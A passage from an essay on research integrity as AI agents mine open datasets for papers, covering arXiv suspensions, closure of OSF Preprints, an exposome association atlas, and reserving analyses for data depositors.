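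Authors who submit unchecked AI output to arXiv now risk a one-year suspension (CERN Courier, 2026). arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note telling the author to insert the real numbers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. After the suspension, some must get about three papers through peer review elsewhere before they can post freely again.

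This rule punishes carelessness, which is fair, but it won't catch a false finding in a tidy paper, such as a chance association reported with genuine references and working code. Anna Abalkina, who studies paper mills, welcomed the rule in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, but said that research has many rules and few ways to enforce them. The server's scientific director expects detection tools to be useful only briefly, because users adapt to them.

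The most drastic response is to close a server. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit, stopped accepting papers on its general-purpose server in August 2025 and made the decision indefinite that October. Its *Update on the Future of OSF Preprints* (2025) cites rising AI content and paper-mill activity, as well as overlap with specialist servers, which have clearer scope and stronger moderation. Fourteen community-run servers on the same platform stayed open.

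### Treating simple associations as already known

Another option is to leave the data open but remove the reward for writing up simple results. Spick and colleagues suggest that journals treat any simple link between one factor and one condition in an open dataset as "effectively already available online". Anyone can compute such a result in minutes, so reporting it adds nothing that merits publication.

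The idea works better if the results really are available. Patel, Ioannidis and Manrai (2025), in *The architecture of exposome-phenome associations*, tested about 119,000 associations in NHANES between 619 exposures, such as pollutants and foods, and 278 measured traits. With a Bonferroni correction, the threshold becomes

0.05 / 119,000 ≈ 0.0000004.

Even so, 5,661 associations passed, and the team reports that 40% replicated across independent samples. Most effects were tiny, with a typical exposure explaining about 0.5% of the variation in a trait and twenty exposures together explaining 3.5%. Anyone can look up the results in an online atlas. The later version of the study, *An atlas of exposome–phenome associations in health and disease risk*, covers ten rounds of the survey from 1999 to 2018.

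An editor could use such an atlas to see whether a submitted association is new and how it compares with thousands of others. The atlas also avoids selective reporting, because the team fixed the list of tests by rule and publishes all the results. But a strict threshold can't rule out that something else causes both the exposure and the trait, so a careful study of one entry, like the one on vitamin D, would still be worth publishing.

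Triggered analysis would suit this job well. Suppose the nurses' survey has 40 columns, which make 780 pairs. When the team posts the data, a program could test every pair at a significance threshold of 0.05/780, or about 0.00006, and publish the full table of results. The 24-minute difference in sleep would easily meet that threshold. A later author could not present the same comparison as a discovery, and readers would know how many tests had been run.

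Some simple results deserve more than a line in a table. Cunha and colleagues point to descriptive studies that showed how income and education affect death rates. A side-effect signal can also matter before anyone has explained it, as with pioglitazone and bladder cancer. Authors could get round the rule by adding a needlessly complicated model to a simple comparison. The rule would also be unfair to the nurses' team, whose main finding is a simple association in data they are about to make public, so journals would need an exception for the people who collected the data.

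### What depositors are owed

The team fears that someone else will publish first. If an agent posts a paper on shifts and sleep an hour after the team deposits its data, a journal may decide eight months later that the team's own paper isn't new. Someone else would then get the credit for the team's two-year survey, and the team would learn to post its next dataset as late as the funder allows.

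Hahnel's datasetpapers credit the dataset and notify its depositor, but the notice comes only with the finished paper, so someone else can still publish an analysis of the data before the depositor does.

His rule that researchers must decide when to release their work applies to unpublished work, such as half-finished analyses in online writing tools, which AI companies might use for training. It doesn't cover data a team has already posted, so the team would need to attach a condition to the deposit to protect its first paper.

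Genome researchers worked out such conditions long before AI agents existed. In 2003, scientists and funders meeting in Fort Lauderdale agreed that large sequencing projects should release data before publication, and that users should in return respect the producers' interest in publishing the first overall analysis. A 2009 workshop in Toronto extended the approach to other large biological datasets. It advised producers to publish a description of the data and their planned analyses, so that others would know which analyses to leave to the producers for a limited time.

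Both agreements relied on professional courtesy, backed by funders and editors. The scientists involved often knew one another, and a lab that published out of turn could expect complaints from colleagues. Social pressure of this kind doesn't affect an AI agent, and the agent will not take an informal agreement into account unless somebody records it where the program looks. A repository could add a field to each record that names the reserved question and the date when the reservation ends. For example, the nurses' team might reserve the effect of shifts on sleep until next March and leave everything else open. A trigger that already checks the licence could check this field too.

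The team could also post the codebook now and keep the answers under embargo until its paper is ready. That gives firmer protection and lets others register plans before anyone outside the team has seen results. But it delays every other use of the data, and the NIH policy limits how long the embargo should last.

### An agent outside every institution

All of these measures need someone to enforce them. Suppose a person with no academic job runs an agent at home and posts its papers on a personal website:

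| Measure | Who can enforce it | What the person at home can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access with registered plans | Data holder | Use copies that others have passed on, or a different open dataset |
| Declarations and automatic rejection | Journals | Publish on the website |
| AI disclosure and human responsibility | Journals and employers | Publish without a name |
| Suspension from a preprint server | The server | Use another server |
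| Treating simple associations as known | Journals and hiring committees | Carry on, if a career was never the aim |
| Reserved questions | Journals and funders | Publish first |
| Notice and credit for depositors | Mostly the person running the agent | Ignore it |

Only the data holder can stop this person before the analysis starts. If the holder keeps the data on its own platform, it could also record each test, which it cannot do once someone has downloaded the files. The company that supplies the model could close the person's account, but that wouldn't stop them from running an open model on their own computer. A licence that requires attribution may be legally enforceable, but protection for plain facts and numbers differs between countries, and few depositors would sue over a missing citation.

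Journals have more power over people who want to publish in them. Hahnel recalls the Information Exchange Groups, a network that NIH ran from 1961 to 1967 to circulate unpublished papers by post. It reached more than 3,600 scientists, then collapsed when journal editors agreed to refuse any paper that had circulated through it. The threat worked because those scientists wanted journal articles. Someone who wants readers but doesn't need a journal article depends instead on search engines, news sites and AI assistants. These could decline to repeat a finding that has no log and no named person behind it, but none of the proposals so far includes this.
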